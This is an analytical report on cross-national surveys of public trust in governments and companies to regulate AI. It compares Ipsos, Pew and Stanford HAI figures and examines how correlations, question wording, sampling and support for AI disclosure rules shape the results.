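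Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of its AI Index, is dated a year later but republishes the same figures, so there is still no trend to measure. The chart does not include China. Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2025), a national edition, adds the only extra country, New Zealand, where 50% of people trusted their government to regulate AI and 39% did not.

Respondents may disagree with the statement because they expect their government to do too little about AI or because they expect it to do too much. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 survey by the Civic Health and Institutions Project in which 41% of Americans said federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% said it would go too far, and about a third were unsure.

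### Does distrust of regulators explain nervousness?

Ipsos suggested in its introduction to the 2025 report that very low trust in the US government "could certainly account for some" of the high nervousness about AI there. If this explanation holds generally, people should be more nervous in countries where trust in the government to regulate AI is lower.

A correlation measures this on a scale from −1 to 1: it is negative if countries high on one measure tend to be low on the other, positive if they tend to be high on both, and near zero if neither pattern holds. To calculate it, take how far each country is above or below the average on both measures, multiply the two distances, and add up the products for all countries. Then divide by the square root of the two sums of squared distances multiplied together. The 30 national agree shares give:

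- trust in regulation and nervousness: 126 ÷ √(4,989 × 2,252) ≈ 0.04
- trust in regulation and excitement: 3,907 ÷ √(4,989 × 6,107) ≈ 0.71

Across all 30 countries, trust in regulation is strongly correlated with excitement and almost uncorrelated with nervousness. With so few countries, any correlation between about −0.36 and 0.36 could easily be due to chance, so a modest link with nervousness remains possible.

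The United States fits Ipsos's theory well, with 31% trusting the government and 64% nervous about AI products. Japan contradicts it, with almost the same level of trust (32%) but only 29% nervous, by far the lowest share of any country. In Japan, 54% disagreed that AI products make them nervous, so neutral answers alone don't explain the low figure. India and Chile are opposite exceptions, with about two-thirds trusting their government but at least 60% nervous.

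Japan has a large influence on the correlation for nervousness. It contributes +508 to the sum of products, which totals only +126 across all 30 countries. Without Japan, the correlation becomes −0.15, still too weak to distinguish from chance.

The type of sample matters even more:

| Countries | Correlation with nervousness | Correlation with excitement |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 17 with representative samples | −0.26 | 0.20 |
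| 16 with representative samples, excluding Japan | −0.64 | 0.26 |
| India and the 12 with connected samples | 0.00 | 0.61 |

The strong correlation between trust in regulation and excitement about AI comes largely from the difference between the two groups of countries. India and the countries with connected samples average 64% on both measures, compared with 46% on trust and 43% on excitement in the other 17. Within those 17, the relationship is weak. For example, 69% of South Koreans are excited about AI but only 46% trust their government to regulate it, while 43% of Argentinians are excited and 61% trust their government.

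The difference between the groups may be real, since many of the countries with connected samples are fast-growing economies where people expect a lot from AI. It could also come from the samples themselves or from a habit of agreeing with statements. That habit would raise reported trust, excitement and nervousness together, because respondents express all three by agreeing. It could therefore hide a negative relationship between trust and nervousness when all 30 countries are pooled.

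The correlation of −0.26 across all 17 representative samples is the fairer result, and it could be due to chance. The −0.64 across 16 countries is statistically significant and is the best support for Ipsos's theory in its own data, but it depends on removing Japan after seeing that Japan doesn't fit, and trying enough subsets will eventually produce a strong correlation.

Comparing countries also can't show whether the people in a country who don't trust their government to regulate AI are the ones who are nervous about it. Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) compared people within each of 25 countries. In 19 of them, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than people who were more concerned than excited. The gap was 35 points in Greece. Differences in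 sampling between countries can't produce this result, because each comparison is between people who answered the same country's survey.

It is unclear whether people worry about AI because they think nobody competent is overseeing it, or doubt that any government could control it because they already fear it. How much people trust institutions in general could also shape both attitudes. A year later, in the global introduction to *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), Ipsos still called trust in regulation "one component" of the tension around AI. That description fits the American case and Pew's findings reasonably well, but the 30-country comparison adds little support.

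### Do people trust governments more than companies?

Summarizing the 2025 results in *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, Carmichael (2025) wrote that people are "more likely to trust governments than business on AI". He compared the 54% who trust their government to regulate AI responsibly with the 48% who trust that companies using AI will protect their personal data.

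Ipsos asked about different tasks for governments and companies, so the six-point difference doesn't show whom people would rather have in charge of AI. A person could trust their bank to keep their records safe while doubting that politicians understand AI well enough to write rules for it. Someone else could expect good rules from the government but expect companies to break them.

The full report goes further in its heading "More trust governments than companies developing AI", although the survey statement was about companies that *use* AI. These include banks, which people may trust far more than AI developers.

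Even taken at face value, the headline doesn't hold everywhere:

| Country | Government, to regulate AI (%) | Companies, to protect data (%) | Government's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 81 | 64 | +17 |
| Chile | 67 | 50 | +17 |
| Sweden | 46 | 29 | +17 |
| India | 65 | 66 | −1 |
| United States | 31 | 33 | −2 |
| Italy | 50 | 54 | −4 |
| South Africa | 55 | 59 | −4 |
| Hungary | 33 | 55 | −22 |
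| Country average | 54 | 48 | +6 |

Respondents trusted governments more than companies in 23 countries and companies more in five, with ties in Peru and Thailand. Of the five, only Hungary clearly favored companies. Italy's four-point gap is borderline for a sample of 1,000, and the gaps in the other three are within the likely margin of error. In the United States, 58% of respondents disagreed with the statement about governments, and the same share disagreed with the one about companies.

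Hungarians trust companies with their data about as much as Italians do, so the reversal comes from Hungarians' low trust in government. Many respondents may answer a question about AI regulation based on their general opinion of whoever is in power. Poushter and colleagues found that in most of the countries they studied, supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to trust their country to regulate AI. A change of government could therefore change a country's figure without any change in AI policy.

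### Trust in companies to regulate themselves

The Monitor has no question about whether people trust companies to regulate AI or themselves. None appears in the international reports of 2024, 2025 or 2026. The statements Ipsos tracked from 2022 to 2025, which Stanford HAI charts, don't cover self-regulation, and neither do the trust statements in the New Zealand editions of 2025 and 2026.

Ipsos came closer to measuring this trust in separate American polls, all from 2023, but the results vary greatly with the wording of the questions. In a poll that Marketing Dive, a trade publication, reported in May, 53% of Americans said it was the job of companies developing tools such as ChatGPT to control the risks, but 75% had little or no trust in those companies to do it.

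In July, Ipsos asked 1,000 adults whether they trusted tech companies to keep their commitment to develop AI responsibly. In *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards* (2023), Ipsos reported that 48% did and 42% did not. Among people who used AI, 67% did. The day after publishing these results, Ipsos reported in *Few Americans trust the companies developing AI systems to do so responsibly* (2023) that an "overwhelming majority" did not trust the groups and companies developing AI to do so responsibly. Most respondents in that poll did not trust the federal government to regulate AI either.

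Opinion can't have changed that much in a day. The results probably differed partly because the more favourable question mentioned a specific commitment, which gave respondents something concrete to believe in. It also asked about "tech companies", a phrase that may bring familiar brands to mind. Despite this trust in the commitments, 71% of respondents and 80% of AI users wanted Congress to turn them into legal requirements.

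The following month, YouGov asked about self-regulation more directly in a poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 82% of American voters said they did not trust tech executives to regulate AI. They supported regulation by a federal agency, 56% to 14%. The word "executives" may have lowered trust, since people often think worse of company bosses than of the companies whose products they use.

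Pew's 2026 report, as covered in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, provides the nearest recent comparison between government and companies. It found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop it responsibly. Both questions are about AI and use a confidence scale, so they are easier to compare than Ipsos's two statements. The results suggest that Americans distrust the government somewhat more than they distrust companies, the reverse of Ipsos's global headline.

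Pew asked about two different tasks, regulating AI and developing it. The report also draws on several surveys from 2024 to 2026, so the two answers may not come from the same interviews. The eight-point difference between them is weak evidence that Americans would prefer companies to regulate themselves, especially when so many tell other pollsters they want binding rules.

### Why Pew finds more trust in governments

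In the same spring as Ipsos's survey, Pew Research Center (2025) asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI. A median of 55% had at least some trust in their own country, and 32% did not.

Pew's 55% looks almost identical to Ipsos's 54%, but this is a coincidence. The two lists of countries differ, and Pew reports a median, the middle country's result, while Ipsos reports a mean. The median of Ipsos's 30 results is about 50%. In individual countries the two surveys are much further apart:

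| Country | Ipsos, 2025 (%) | Pew, 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| India | 65 | 89 |
| Germany | 49 | about two-thirds or more |
| Netherlands | 48 | about two-thirds or more |
| United States | 31 | 44 |

Pew found more trust in all four. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. Ipsos asked about "the government", which may make people think of the politicians in office. Pew asked about the country, which can also include its courts, regulators and civil service. A Dutch respondent who dislikes the current cabinet may still trust the national data protection authority.

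The surveys also use different thresholds for trust. Pew counts anyone with at least "some" trust, whereas Ipsos requires agreement with the plain statement "I trust". Pew also asked about regulating AI *effectively*, while Ipsos asked about regulating it *responsibly*. Someone might think a government can control AI but expect it to use that power badly.

The American results support the explanation that people answer differently when asked about their "country" than about their "government". When Pew asked about trust in the United States to regulate AI, 44% had at least some trust and 47% did not. When it asked about confidence in the US government, 67% had little or none. At most a third had more, which is close to Ipsos's 31%. Trust may also have fallen between the two Pew surveys, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

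Sampling could also matter. Pew recruits its American panel by drawing home addresses at random, while Ipsos uses people willing to join online surveys. It isn't clear from this which survey should find more trust. In Germany and the Netherlands, where Ipsos considers its samples representative, wording seems more likely to explain the difference.

In India, sampling probably plays a larger part. Ipsos's sample covers the upper and middle classes of towns and cities, whereas Pew's Indian surveys normally include rural areas. The interview method is a less likely reason for the 24-point gap, because Ipsos also did most of its 2025 Indian interviews face-to-face. A lower threshold for counting someone as trusting can't explain Pew's finding that 71% of Indians had "a lot" of trust in their country to regulate AI.

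The Ipsos and Pew surveys both found much higher trust in India than in the United States, but they differ on how common distrust is in northern Europe. Ipsos found Germans and the Dutch almost evenly divided, while Pew found clear majorities with at least some trust. Either result alone could give the wrong impression of how much support a German or Dutch regulator has.

Stanford HAI reports that in the same Pew survey, about as many Americans trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively (43%) as trusted the United States (44%). Across the 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

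### Support for disclosure and other rules

People who distrust their government as a regulator can still want regulation. In Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), 68% of Americans said the government should regulate AI to ensure public safety, and 61% said it should do so for economic stability. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, Ipsos' overview of American polling, only about one in ten Americans wanted no regulation by March 2026.

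The Monitor measures support for one possible rule, that products and services using AI "should have to disclose that use". An average of 79% agreed in 2025, including 40% who agreed strongly, and 80% agreed in 2026. The one-point change is within the margin of error for the average.

Support for disclosure varies much less between countries than trust does. In 2025 it ranged from 66% in Japan to 91% in Indonesia, half the spread of answers to the regulation question. Support was high even in less trusting countries, at 84% in the Netherlands, 82% in Hungary and 79% in the United States, so a general reluctance to agree with survey statements can't explain their low trust.

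India's figure rose from 67% in 2025, one of the lowest that year, to 83% in 2026. This rise is again hard to interpret because the interviews changed from mostly face-to-face to online.

The high support is also for a principle, stated without costs or details. Respondents did not have to decide whether a shop should label every product description that AI helped to write, or whether the principle covers spam filters. Stanford HAI reports that when Ipsos and Google asked people to choose, 58% prioritized advances in science, medicine and other fields, while 41% prioritized protecting industries through regulation. The two results are compatible because that question was about protecting industries rather than consumers.

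Ipsos describes the Trump administration's earlier policy as not regulating AI at all. But Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government early access to top models, and that the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models temporarily. Ipsos's 31% and Pew's 67% predate these steps, so they don't show how Americans have responded to them.
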